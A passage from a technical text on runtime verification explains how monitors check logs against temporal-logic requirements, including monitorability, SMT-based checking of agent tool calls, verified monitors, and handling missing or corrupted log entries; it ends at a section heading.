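MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, handles rules of this kind. As *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) explains, the logic uses relations to represent entities and the connections between them. We can think of a relation as a database table. To find violations at minute 90, the monitor takes the table of large payments, {(17, 2000)}, and removes every payment whose invoice appears in the table of invoices approved in the last hour, {18}. The remaining row, (17, 2000),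 gives the invoice and amount of the payment that violates the rule.

This approach can't handle every use of negation. Infinitely many invoice numbers satisfy "not approved", so no finite table can hold them all. The monitor can still evaluate "paid and not approved" by starting from the finite table of payments and removing those that were approved. MonPoly therefore restricts where negation may appear. In *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History*, this restriction ruled out one of the two properties that the researchers wanted to compare.

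A simpler technique is to split the log by invoice and check a propositional formula on each part. Xie and Hallé point out that if every event belongs to at most one part, the parts together are no longer than the original log, so the total time still grows linearly with the log's length. But a formula checked on one invoice can't refer to another, so this technique can't check a rule against paying two invoices to the same account within an hour.

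Time windows also require memory. A monitor that evaluates F<sub>[3,7]</sub> p while scanning a log with one entry per time unit may have to store eight entries. The buffer can grow with the length of the window, and therefore exponentially in the number of digits needed to write that length. For example, the one-week window in the homework rule from Bersani and colleagues is 604,800,000 milliseconds long, which takes only nine digits to write.

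The natural remedy is to split one long window into several short ones, but under the usual semantics this can change the verdict. Bersani and colleagues show this with a log that has entries at times 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. At time 1, F<sub>[3,7]</sub> p is true because p holds at time 6. The split formula is true if p holds three to four units from now, or if "p holds within the next three units" is true exactly four units from now. At time 1 the first part is false, and the second also counts as false because it refers to time 5, where the log has no entry. The whole formula is therefore false. Their alternative, lazy semantics, also evaluates temporal subformulas at times without an entry, which makes the split correct. Their tool can then distribute a large log over a cluster without any one computer running out of memory.

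### Unfolding the formula for a solver

Instead of filling in a table, a program can write out everything the formula requires of a particular log. Take the rule that each deletion needs an earlier approval. For the five-event log it becomes

$$\neg d_1 \;\land\; (d_2 \rightarrow a_1) \;\land\; (d_3 \rightarrow a_1 \lor a_2) \;\land\; \dots \;\land\; (d_5 \rightarrow a_1 \lor a_2 \lor a_3 \lor a_4),$$

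where $d_i$ means that event $i$ is a deletion and $a_i$ that it is an approval. The temporal operators have disappeared, leaving a ground formula, which contains no quantifiers or free variables. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true together, can then decide it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check language-model agents' tool calls this way. One of their examples is an agent that processes dashcam video. Event 3 estimates the camera's own motion and outputs the estimate as M. Event 5 uses M to align two video frames. A rule requires validation of M before any later step uses it. For event 5, the unfolded rule is

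$$\text{uses}(e_5) \rightarrow \bigvee_{e' \text{ before } e_5} \big(\text{validates}(e') \land \text{target}(e') = \text{transform}(e_5)\big).$$

In the log, transform(e₅) = M, and no earlier event validates M. The agent did validate its final output, but that was a different file, and the validation came later. The facts in the log contradict the condition on event 5, so the solver finds them jointly unsatisfiable and the monitor reports a violation.

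Such rules grow quickly when written out in full. An "earlier" rule on $n$ events needs $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 10 for five events and about 50 million for 10,000. A table needs only one row for "once approved", because each entry depends on the previous entry and the current event. The table is therefore better for simple ordering rules on long logs.

A solver is useful when a requirement refers to an unknown number. *Trace-Checking CPS Properties* (Menghi, Viganò and colleagues, 2020) describes a satellite whose rotation rate must settle around some value c of at most 1.5° per second after a change of mode. The engineers don't know c, and a table can't have a row for every real number. The paper's tool, ThEodorE, combines the log with the negation of the requirement and uses a solver to search for a counterexample. If the combination is unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and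 the log complies. In VIGIL, the same result means a violation, because Li and colleagues don't negate the requirement. Anyone connecting a new solver to an existing monitor has to check whether the requirement is negated, because a mistake reverses every verdict.

ThEodorE's language could express all 212 requirements in the satellite study by Menghi and colleagues, while STL could express 102. But ThEodorE's solver may return "unknown", because the logic it uses is undecidable in general. ThEodorE produced a verdict within an hour for 74.5% of 747 log-requirement pairs. Where STL could express the requirement, the STL tool Breach gave a verdict slightly more often than ThEodorE, so engineers would do well to try STL, the simpler language, first.

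### Stored logs and live monitors

Someone with the complete log can read it in any order. Xie and Hallé use this by storing each row of the table as a string of bits. A processor can then apply "and", "or" or "not" to 64 events in one operation. For "always", the program searches backwards for the last 0, writes 0 up to and including that position, and writes 1 after it. In the five-event example, the last 0 in the implication's row is at event 5, so a single search gives 00000.

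In tests of 57 formulas with 2 to 20 operators on random logs of up to a million events, evaluating formulas with bit strings was between 1.1 and 10.8 times as fast as using BeepBeep, a monitor that processes events one at a time. The bit-string program handled millions of events per second. It usually needed slightly more memory than BeepBeep because it has to hold entire bit strings. For some formulas, such as (F G φ) ∧ ψ, BeepBeep needed far more memory. F G φ remains undecided until the log ends, so BeepBeep has to store every result for ψ until then.

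A live monitor has this waiting problem whenever a formula refers to the future. *mstlo* (2026), a tool for monitoring STL, defines a formula's temporal depth as the furthest it refers into the future. G<sub>[0,10]</sub> F<sub>[0,5]</sub> φ has a depth of 15 time units, so a monitor that waits for complete information has to store 15 units of the signal. Instead of waiting, a monitor can return a range that contains every robustness value still possible. Halfway through the delivery round, when the smallest gap so far is 5.8 m, this range is from −5 to 0.8 m. The lower end is −5 m because a gap can't be less than zero. When the log is complete, the range shrinks to a single number.

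Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used one set of specifications for both stored and live data from their ARTIS unmanned aircraft. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, by Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, describes the project, which took about a year. The project team interviewed the engineers responsible for each component and wrote the requirements in Lola, a language that defines new data streams by equations over the logged ones. For live use, the team mostly kept to specifications without unlimited lookahead, which Lola can monitor in constant memory.

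One specification detects jumps in the position signal by comparing the distance between successive GPS positions with the distance the aircraft should have covered at its measured velocity. If the GPS distance exceeds the expected distance by more than 1 m, the monitor reports an invalid signal. At 50 samples per second, an aircraft flying at 10 m/s covers 0.2 m between samples, so a shift of 1.5 m from one sample to the next would trigger the report.

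The offline tests used logs of simulated flights lasting up to 15 minutes, or 45,000 samples per signal. The monitor processed the logs within seconds on a dual-core computer, using less than 1.5 MB of memory. Adolf and colleagues also ran it over collections of existing logs to find suitable thresholds. Writing the specification for this kind of check takes much more effort than computing the verdict.

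### Locating a violation

A verdict of "violated" alone is of little help to an engineer whose log is so long that it is impractical to read by hand. The 361 satellite logs that Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022) worked with in *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* averaged 438,224 records each.

For G(gap ≥ 5), the worst moment is the sample with the smallest margin. For an unfolded formula, the solver can return a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of conditions that contradicts the log but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. In the dashcam example, the core contains only the condition on event 5, so it identifies the step that used M without validation.

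Some violations have no single offending event. One of the satellite requirements is that a certain angle show at least one spike less than 90° high and less than 0.5 s wide. In an example from Boufaied and colleagues, the log contains two spikes, one 153.5° high and 1.8 s wide and the other 203.5° high and 4.2 s wide. The log violates the requirement because it has no spike small and narrow enough, and an engineer needs to see the measurements of the spikes that did occur.

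They compiled 34 such causes with the satellite's engineers. For each one, they can prove that any log containing it violates the property. A violation may also have a cause that isn't on the list. Their tool finished within a minute for about 84% of the pairs of log and property in the satellite data, and gave a diagnosis in nearly all of those cases.

These explanations show which part of the log conflicts with the formula. They do not show why the agent skipped the validation, and finding out may require its instructions or source code.

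### Verifying the monitor

A monitor is itself a program and can contain mistakes. *FCP* (2026) describes a compiler that turns properties into monitors written in the hardware language Verilog. When the researchers compared the monitors with a reference definition, they found three defects in the compiler. After repairs, the two agreed on all 1,747,852 compared cycles. The researchers then deliberately changed the monitors to see how many errors the comparison would catch. It detected 1,436 of 1,840 changes, but only 14 of 120 where the monitor read text strings, so a monitor can pass a very large test and still be wrong.

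A proof can cover every input. For a log monitor, the theorem to aim for is that for every formula φ in the supported language and every log σ,

$$\text{monitor}(\varphi, \sigma) = \text{satisfied} \iff \sigma \models \varphi,$$

where the right-hand side means that σ satisfies φ according to the logic's definition. Proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL can check each step of such a proof mechanically. VeriMon, which *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) cites as a formally verified monitoring tool, comes from work in Isabelle/HOL. The bibliography of *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) includes a verified monitor for a first-order logic with time limits, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, and verified monitors for Lola, the language in the DLR project.

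Another approach is to prove each generated monitor correct separately. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, do this for Copilot, which translates specifications into C programs. Their verifier runs alongside the compiler and proves that the specification and the C program give equivalent outputs on equivalent inputs. It also proves that the C program either can't crash or crashes only where the specification would. A compiler defect then matters less, because the proof for an incorrect monitor should fail.

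*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) presents verified programs that check agent logs for four kinds of conflict between agents sharing data. In one constructed case, a booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent then books the trip for 14 June. The detector searches the log for an operation that read a value, then committed its result after another operation had changed that value.

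Khan used Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, to prove the detectors sound and complete. Soundness means that every conflict a detector reports is in the log, and completeness means that it reports every conflict in the log. For completeness, Verus checks that at each step of the search loop, the part already searched contains no conflict, so if the search ends without finding one, the log contains none. Khan also proved that a two-record log with a conflict exists, because a detector for an impossible condition would be correct without ever reporting anything.

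These theorems cover conflicts as formally defined. For one of the four, in which agents build on work that another agent later retracts, the proof uses a broader condition that may include harmless cases. The booking detector may also report conflicts that made no difference, since Khan accepts that an agent shown the new value might have produced the same output.

The proofs also depend on software that was not verified in the same project. Khan lists the Verus type system, its standard library and the solver it uses. The proofs about programs that prevent conflicts also rely on two axioms about how text corresponds to numbers and three unproved statements about locks. The code that converts stored records into the verified function's input is also unverified, and an error there can change the verdict. If the code rounds gaps to one decimal place, a gap of 4.96 m becomes 5.0 m, and a verified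 monitor accepts a log that violates the rule. The parser that reads the formula can also introduce errors, because a misplaced bracket can turn one requirement into another.

Proving a monitor correct does not fix errors in the formula either, so a verified monitor would reproduce them. In the DLR specification as Adolf and colleagues print it, the fuel warnings use a variable that measures the fraction of fuel used as if it were the fraction left. That fraction is zero at the first sample, so "Urgent: Refill Fuel!" would appear even with a full tank. The same listing includes a check for landings that take more than 20 seconds. It sets its timer to zero whenever the aircraft is in the landing state, but reports an error only if the aircraft is in that state and the timer exceeds 20, so it can never report an error.

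Within these limits, the first of the four claims, that the log satisfies the formula, can be proven for any formula with computable predicates and quantifiers that range over a finite set of values. The table of truth values is the proof, and a short independent program can check it column by column, so nobody has to trust the monitor that produced it. The delivery vehicle's log can be checked without such a program, because anyone with the file can sort the column of gaps, find 5.8 at the top and compare it with 5.

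## What a finite record can settle about a run that continues

A finite log can settle a requirement about the whole run only if every possible continuation gives the same answer. The delivery vehicle's log stopped before its round ended, so even if every logged value is exact, the smallest logged gap of 5.8 m doesn't prove that the gap stayed at or above 5 m for the rest of the round, as G(gap ≥ 5) requires.

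### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Let $L$ be the set of infinite runs that meet a requirement, and let $u$ be a finite log of the beginning of a run. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls $u$ a good prefix if $uw \in L$ for every infinite continuation $w$, and a bad prefix if $uw \notin L$ for every $w$. If no finite extension of $u$ is good or bad, $u$ is an ugly prefix, and further observation cannot settle whether the run meets the requirement.

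Some prefixes are not good, bad or ugly. The vehicle's log is an example for G(gap ≥ 5). It is not good, because the next gap could be 4 m, and it is not bad, because the gap could stay at or above 5 m forever. It is not ugly either, because a single further sample of 4 m would make it bad.

The three-valued verdict reports whether a prefix is good or bad:

$$[u \models \varphi]_3 = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } uw \models \varphi \text{ for every infinite } w \\ \text{violated} & \text{if } uw \not\models \varphi \text{ for every infinite } w \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

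By the definition of safety, every run that breaks a safety property has a bad prefix, so a finite log can refute the property. Confirming it is harder, because every possible continuation of the log $u$ must satisfy it. If some continuation violates the property, the resulting run has a bad prefix, which is either no longer than $u$, so that $u$ is already bad, or a finite extension of $u$. So unless $u$ is good, some finite number of further events (possibly none) can make it bad. For G(gap ≥ 5), one more sample below 5 is always enough, so no log of a continuing run can confirm the property, whatever its length.

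A monitor can't compute three-valued verdicts by combining the verdicts on a formula's parts. For example, before the first event, "the lid is open at some point, or it is closed at some point" is certain to hold, although each half is inconclusive. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses formula progression, a method that avoids this problem. After each event, it rewrites the whole formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy.

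The rule from the previous section, that a software agent must delete nothing between a request for approval and the approval, is φ = G(request → (¬delete U approved)). After the first request, the remaining requirement is (¬delete U approved) ∧ φ. Reading a file doesn't change it. The approval reduces it to φ, and the deletion that follows leaves φ unchanged. The second request brings back (¬delete U approved) ∧ φ, and the log ends there, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the next event were a deletion, the formula would become a contradiction and the verdict would be "violated". Amjad and colleagues proved, with every step checked in Isabelle/HOL, that this method finds exactly the good and bad prefixes, provided the program detects every tautology and every contradiction. Fast simplifiers may miss some, and the monitor then reports "inconclusive" when a definite verdict was available.

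### Runs that have ended

Once a run is over, there are no continuations to consider, so G(gap ≥ 5) holds if the gap was at least 5 m at every moment up to the end. This can be checked from a complete, accurate log.

A log can end before the run does. The file may stop because the vehicle shut down, but also because the recorder failed or someone copied the file during the run. An engineer therefore needs a separate entry, such as a shutdown event, that marks the end of the run. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) uses a special symbol for this purpose, which no ordinary event can share.

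It also helps to include the end of the drive in the formula. After the vehicle has parked, someone may walk up to it, and the vehicle would not be at fault. The formula (gap ≥ 5) U parked covers only the drive. Unlike G(gap ≥ 5), it has good prefixes. Once the vehicle has parked after keeping the required gap throughout the drive, the verdict is "satisfied" and nothing later can change it.

Some monitors give a provisional answer while the run continues. RV-LTL, a four-valued logic by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on what the verdict would be if the run ended now. The vehicle's log gets "presumably true" for G(gap ≥ 5), and the agent's log gets "presumably false" because its second request is open. Amjad and colleagues show a weakness of this approach with a light that alternates between on and off. The requirement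 that the light be on infinitely often is presumably true whenever the last entry is "on" and presumably false whenever it is "off", although the light's pattern never changes.

### Four requirements compared

The table shows what a log can settle about four typical requirements, assuming accurate entries.

| Requirement | Run still going: can the log prove it? | Run still going: can the log refute it? | Run ended |
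|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is always at least 5 m: G(gap ≥ 5) | Never | Yes, with one sample below 5 m | Decided by the smallest gap |
| The vehicle eventually returns to base: F at_base | Yes, when it arrives | Never | Decided by whether it arrived |
| It brakes within 1 s of each detection: G(detected → F<sub>[0,1]</sub> braking) | Never | Yes, once 1 s has passed after a detection without braking | Decided, except perhaps for a detection in the last second |
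| Every request is eventually served: G(request → F served) | Never | Never | Decided by whether a request is still open |

The braking rule can't be proven during the run because another detection may always follow. If the vehicle switches off 0.4 s after a detection without having braked, the verdict depends on the monitor's convention for the end of the log.

The last requirement is the least suitable for monitoring. After any finite log, the run satisfies the requirement if the system serves every pending and future request, and violates it if another request arrives and the system never serves anything again. Both continuations are always possible, so every log is an ugly prefix. If the requirement had a deadline, a log could refute it but not prove it, as with the braking rule.

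### Monitorability

A property is monitorable if a definite verdict always remains possible:

$$\forall u \in \Sigma^* \;\exists v \in \Sigma^*:\; uv \text{ is a good or a bad prefix},$$

where $\Sigma^*$ is the set of finite logs. Equivalently, the property has no ugly prefixes. Every safety property is monitorable, by the argument above: each finite log is either good already or has a bad extension. But monitorability does not promise that a verdict will come. G(gap ≥ 5) is monitorable, yet a monitor for a vehicle that keeps its distance for ever will report "inconclusive" for ever.

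"Every request is eventually served" is not monitorable, because a monitor can never reach a definite verdict on it from a finite record. Non-monitorable formulas are common in practice. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites an earlier count in which the monitor could never reach a definite verdict for 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of common software requirements.

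Between these cases lie properties for which monitoring is useful only for a while. Bauer's example is $a \land X(GF\,b)$, where $X$ means "from the next event on". Let $a$ stand for "the self-test passes" and $b$ for "the vehicle is at base". The formula requires the vehicle to pass its self-test at the first event and afterwards to be at base infinitely often. A failed self-test refutes the formula immediately, but once the test passes, no finite series of later events can prove or refute it, so further monitoring is useless. Such a property is weakly monitorable, which requires only that at least one good or bad prefix exist.

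Strong monitorability requires that every run eventually produce a definite verdict. Amjad and colleagues prove that a property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is a safety property and its satisfaction can also always be detected in finite time. "The parcel arrives within two hours" is an example, since the answer is known after two hours at the latest.

An engineer can check in advance whether a formula is monitorable. The older method is to construct the monitor and look for a state from which the monitor can never reach a definite verdict, but this can take memory doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer proved that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete, so it is no harder than deciding whether a formula expresses a safety property.

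A property can be monitorable even if a monitor can reach only one verdict about it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, therefore distinguish properties for which a monitor can detect only satisfaction, only violation, both, or neither. This distinction can expose a mistake in a formula. When the agent's approval rule begins with G, a log can violate it but never satisfy it. Without the G, the rule covers only a request at the first event, and a log can either satisfy or violate it. Both versions are monitorable, but an engineer who expected a "satisfied" verdict would learn from the four-valued result that the G is wrong. Chen and colleagues also apply the test to individual monitor states, so that a program running thousands of monitors can discard those that can no longer reach a verdict.

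### Comparisons between runs

Suppose the vehicle must brake equally hard for pedestrians whatever they wear. This requirement applies to pairs of runs that differ only in the pedestrian's clothing, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. One log may contain encounters with two pedestrians in different coats, but the encounters will usually also differ in distance, speed and light.

Requirements on how several runs relate to one another are known as hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system complies if each of its runs belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and the system complies if the set of all its runs is a member. With $\pi$ and $\pi'$ standing for runs, the braking requirement is

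$$\forall \pi\; \forall \pi':\; \text{same\_except\_clothing}(\pi, \pi') \rightarrow \text{same\_braking}(\pi, \pi').$$

Two suitable logs can refute it. No number of logs can confirm it, because the next pair may differ.

If a requirement mixes "for all" with "there exists", even refutation can become impossible. Chalupa and colleagues give the example of initial-state opacity, a computer security requirement that someone who sees only a system's public outputs must not be able to tell that it started in a secret state. Every run therefore has to look like some run that started in a public state. A monitor that finds no matching run can't report a violation, because a match may still appear. It can't confirm the requirement either, because the next run may have no match.

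One remedy is to construct the missing runs. An engineer supplies a generator, a function that produces every run the system could have from a public start, and possibly some it could not. If none of the generated runs matches an observed run, no real run does either, so the monitor can report a violation. The extra runs cannot cause a false report, but they may make the monitor miss some violations.

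For the braking requirement, extra runs used to search for a pair with unequal braking must instead be runs that the system could really produce. A test team could place the same dummy at the same distance in different coats, or a simulator could redraw the recorded scene. If the system could not really produce a simulated run, a flaw in the images might be mistaken for discrimination by the vehicle.

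### What the system would have done otherwise

After a collision, an investigator may want to know whether the vehicle would have stopped if the pedestrian had stepped out a second earlier. This can't be determined from the log, because two different systems can leave the same log. For example, one system might fail to brake for anyone who appears less than 8 m ahead, while another brakes correctly in every case. If nobody appeared that close during the recorded run, both systems could have left the same log, and no calculation on it can show which one was running.

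If the investigator has the vehicle's software, they can replay the recorded inputs with the pedestrian appearing earlier. If the software is deterministic, the replay is reliable up to the first decision that differs from the log. After that, the vehicle would have been in a different place, its sensors would have picked up different signals, and the pedestrian might have reacted. A simulator has to supply all of this, so the answer depends on the simulator's accuracy.

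Physics alone is sometimes enough to settle what happens after the record ends. A vehicle travelling at 6 m/s that can brake at no more than 4 m/s² needs at least 4.5 m to stop. If someone steps out 3 m ahead and stays there, no braking software could have stopped the vehicle in time.

### Other orderings of concurrent actions

Robots and vehicles run many processes at once, and the order of entries in the log partly reflects chance. Suppose one process on the delivery vehicle closes the lid and another starts the motor. The lid must be closed before the vehicle moves. A log that shows "close" followed by "start" satisfies this requirement, but if neither process waits for the other, the motor could have started first.

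*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) calls two actions independent if observing them in one order implies that the reverse order was also possible. Given a list of independent actions, a program can rearrange a recorded run into other runs that the system could have produced, and check those too. If the recorded run meets the requirement but a rearranged one doesn't, the log proves that the system can violate the requirement. This proof depends on the list being correct, and the list has to come from knowledge of the program. If the motor process waits for a signal from the lid that the log doesn't record, the reported violation is a false alarm.

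The number of possible orderings grows fast. Two processes with ten actions each, all independent across the processes, allow 184,756 of them. Leucker's alternative is to evaluate the formula on a partial order, which orders only the events whose sequence was not accidental. The monitor then checks every state that any of the orderings would pass through. In one of these states the motor has started and the lid is still open, so the monitor reports a violation whichever order the log shows. However, the monitor can become very large. In the worst case, its size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as "until" operators are nested more deeply. Leucker leaves a practical implementation to future work.

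Researchers have called the search through alternative orderings "predictive runtime verification". Leucker points out that the term also means using knowledge of the program to predict how the current run may continue.

### Predicting the rest of the run

The three-valued verdict is based on every continuation of the log, including those the system could never produce. A model that rules some of them out can turn "inconclusive" into a definite verdict. Bollig gives the example of a system that repeats an ordinary event $p$ until either a successful reset $r$ or an error $e$ occurs, but not both, and then repeats $p$ forever. The requirement is that no error ever occurs. No finite log could confirm this on its own, but with the model the verdict becomes "satisfied" as soon as $r$ appears, because the model contains no run in which $e$ follows $r$. The verdict is correct only if this is also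 true of the real system.

Fischer requires much less knowledge of the system, which may be an unknown Markov chain with finitely many states. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The monitor has to observe the states directly and be given a number $p_{\min} > 0$ such that every transition that can occur has at least this probability. It doesn't need the number of states.

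The monitor builds a graph of the states and transitions observed so far, combined with the states of an automaton that tracks the formula. If the current state has occurred before, the graph contains exactly one group of states that the run can circulate in and that has no observed exit. The monitor predicts that the run will stay in this group forever and keep revisiting all its states. If so, the run satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor outputs "false" or "true" accordingly.

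The prediction can be wrong only if the group has an exit that the run has not yet taken. Let $m$ be the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the group. If an exit with probability of at least $p_{\min}$ existed, the run would have passed it by at least $m$ times. The confidence score is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 - p_{\min}}\right)^{m}.$$

Suppose the delivery vehicle has completed 460 identical rounds of base, outward trip, delivery and return trip, and the requirement is that it keep returning to base for ever. A three-valued monitor could never decide this. Fischer's monitor outputs "true", and with $p_{\min} = 0.01$ the score is about 102. The observed rounds are then at least 102 times as likely under the best-fitting chain as under any chain in which the prediction might fail. This likelihood ratio doesn't mean the prediction has a 102 in 103 probability of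 being correct. That would require a distribution over the systems that might have produced the log, and Fischer considers such a distribution inappropriate for systems that people design.

The score depends heavily on $p_{\min}$, which can't be determined from the log. If the vehicle has a 0.1% chance of breaking down on each trip, $p_{\min}$ is at most 0.001, and the score for the same 460 rounds falls to about 1.6. Without any lower limit, the score is 1 for every log.

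Under these assumptions, Fischer proves that with probability 1 the prediction is eventually correct and the score then grows without bound. But a log cannot be used to tell whether that point has been reached, and predictions made before it may change. The monitor also returns "inconclusive" whenever the formula is undecided and the current state is new. For a vehicle that logs position, speed and gap to the centimetre, almost every state is new. Engineers can group similar measurements into coarser states, but one state may then cover both a vehicle that is speeding up and one that is braking, and their next states will have different probabilities. Wear causes a similar problem. If the battery weakens with each round, the probability of a breakdown rises over time, but the score keeps rising as if that probability were constant.

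## Missing samples, clock errors and tampering

The delivery vehicle's log satisfies G(gap ≥ 5), but it contains only ten measurements a second. To conclude that the vehicle stayed at least 5 m away throughout the recording, we need to know how much the gap could have changed in the 0.1 s between samples. We also need to know whether entries are missing, how accurate the clocks are and whether anyone has edited the file. We assume for now that every value was accurate when the software wrote it, which excludes errors such as a detector overlooking a person.

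### Between two samples

A limit on how fast the gap can change is enough to bound it between samples. Let the gap change by at most $L$ metres per second, and let two samples $a$ and $b$ lie $\Delta$ seconds apart. At a time $s$ after the first sample, the gap $x(s)$ satisfies

$$x(s) \ge a - Ls \qquad \text{and} \qquad x(s) \ge b - L(\Delta - s).$$

The first inequality holds because the gap has had only $s$ seconds to shrink from $a$. The second holds because it has only $\Delta - s$ seconds left to grow to $b$. Adding the two and dividing by 2 gives

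$$x(s) \ge \frac{a + b - L\Delta}{2}.$$

This bound is the tightest possible without further knowledge, because a gap that shrinks at the maximum rate and then grows at the maximum rate reaches it exactly.

If the vehicle never exceeds 6 m/s and nobody ahead of it moves faster than 9 m/s, then $L$ = 15 m/s. The gap is at least 5.8 m in every logged sample, so it was at least (5.8 + 5.8 − 1.5)/2 = 5.05 m between samples. This still proves the requirement, with 0.05 m to spare.

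This proof could fail if a single sample were lost. The gap was 6.1 m in the sample before the closest approach and 6.6 m in the sample after it. If the recorder had skipped the 5.8 m sample between them, these two samples would be 0.2 s apart and the lower bound on the gap would fall to (6.1 + 6.6 − 3)/2 = 4.85 m. The verdict would then be inconclusive, because the log would fit both a gap that stayed above 5 m and one that didn't.

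The log also violates the assumption just after the closest approach, where the gap rises from 6.6 to 9.0 m in 0.1 s, a rate of 24 m/s. Probably the nearest person stepped out of the vehicle's path, and the next sample refers to someone further away. The proof still works under the weaker assumption that the gap may jump upwards but never shrinks faster than 15 m/s. Only the first inequality then holds for that interval, giving a lower bound of 6.6 − 1.5 = 5.1 m. The other intervals keep the stronger bound as long as the gap doesn't jump within them. Someone stepping out from behind a parked van would violate even the weaker assumption, because the gap would drop instantly.

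### Filling longer gaps with a model

Sensor faults can interrupt a log for seconds, and some devices record rarely to save energy. Over such long intervals, a limit on how fast a value can change is of little use. If the gap between two vehicles can change by up to 15 m/s, two samples taken a second apart must average at least 12.5 m to prove that the gap never fell below 5 m between them. A model of how the system moves can narrow the possibilities by giving a reachable set, which contains every state the modelled system could have entered.

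Ghosh and André (2022), in *Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs*, apply this idea to systems whose internal workings are unknown. They point out that joining the recorded samples with straight lines is arbitrary and can make an unsafe run look safe. Allowing any behaviour at all between samples is no better, since every interruption would then count as potentially unsafe. They use a deliberately loose model that should include everything the real system can do. The state $x$ at one time step determines the next state by

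$$x^{+} = A x, \qquad A \in \Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a set of matrices, because the exact one is unknown. From a set of starting states $\theta_0$, the states reachable after $t$ steps are

$$RS(\Lambda, \theta_0, t) = \bigcup_{A \in \Lambda} A^{t}\,\theta_0 .$$

One of their examples uses the matrices

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \alpha \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad 2 \le \alpha \le 3.$$

From the state (1, 1), the first coordinate lies between 3 and 4 after one step, between 7 and 10 after two, and between 15 and 22 after three. If values above 20 are unsafe, steps 1 and 2 were safe even if nobody recorded them, but step 3 may have been unsafe. A new sample lets the calculation restart from a measured state, so the uncertainty doesn't keep growing.

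The samples themselves may be imprecise. If a sensor with an error of up to 5% reads 1, the calculation starts from the interval [0.95, 1.05]. For several variables, Ghosh and André use zonotopes, which are convex, centrally symmetric shapes bounded by flat faces.

A live monitor can use the same calculation to decide when to measure next. In the matrix example, no violation can occur before step 3, so measuring earlier would waste energy. Ghosh and André prove that their monitor can skip such samples without missing a violation at any time step. Their result applies to a monitor that only observes, and a controller that has to correct the system may need the skipped measurements.

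The method was tested on randomly generated logs for an anaesthesia model, an adaptive cruise controller and an aircraft flying an orbit. The tests varied the number of samples and the uncertainty in their values and timestamps. Such experiments can show how the algorithms perform, but not whether the models include everything a patient or a car might do.

The guarantee covers only the model's time steps, so a violation could still occur between two of them. The rate limit can rule out such a violation. If the reachable sets show that a signal was at least $a$ at one step and at least $b$ at the next, the earlier bound for two samples applies to $a$ and $b$.

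### Lost, repeated, reordered and corrupted entries

If an entry is missing from a log of events, such as a list of tool calls, the entries around it don't limit what it could have been.

*What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) reports that data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover arrive out of order, with some low-priority messages days late. Even a channel built for debugging processors can lose data during a burst of events. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) reports that lost telemetry on drones has caused spurious readings, so engineers have had to adjust monitors by hand.

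Both papers describe errors as combinations of four changes to a finite log. An entry can disappear, appear twice, swap places with its neighbour, or turn into a different entry. A property is immune to a change if that change never alters the three-valued verdict. The table applies this definition to three requirements.

| Change to the log | The gap is always at least 5 m | Every deletion has an earlier approval | No invoice is paid twice |
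|---|---|---|---|
| An entry appears twice | Immune | Immune | Can create a false violation |
| Two neighbours swap places | Immune | Can create or hide a violation | Immune |
| An entry disappears | Can hide a violation | Can create or hide a violation | Can hide a violation |
| An entry turns into another | Can create or hide a violation | Can create or hide a violation | Can create or hide a violation |

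Kauffman and colleagues prove that a property immune to one change of a given kind is immune to any number of them, because each change leaves the verdict the same. A property immune to swapping two adjacent events is therefore immune to any reordering, including one caused by messages that arrive days late.

Ferguson and colleagues prove that a property is immune to corruption only if it has the same verdict on every log, so no useful property is immune. Replacing enough entries can turn any log into any other of the same length. If replacing a single entry never changed the verdict, a log full of violations would therefore get the same verdict as a perfect log of the same length.

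Without full immunity, an individual verdict on the received log may still be trustworthy, meaning that the monitor would also return it for the original log. When entries can get lost, "violated" is trustworthy for any property where adding events to a violating run never makes the run satisfy the property. G(gap ≥ 5) is such a property, so one logged gap of 4.9 m refutes it, whatever else is missing. A finished log without a violation can't confirm G(gap ≥ 5) unless there is evidence that nothing is missing.

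Kauffman and colleagues had stated that, when events are missing from a log, a "violated" verdict is trustworthy only for properties with this feature. Ferguson and colleagues found a counterexample, "the parcel is eventually delivered". This property lacks the feature because inserting a delivery into a run without one makes the run satisfy the property. A "violated" verdict is still trustworthy for it, but only trivially, because no finite log can justify that verdict.

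Engineers can detect many missing, duplicated or reordered log entries by numbering each entry as the software creates it. A jump from 411 to 413 shows that an entry is missing, but not what it contained. A repeated number indicates a duplicate, and a number out of sequence indicates reordering. Numbering doesn't reveal entries missing from the end of the log. Regular timestamps serve the same purpose for sampled signals.

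#### A limited number of errors

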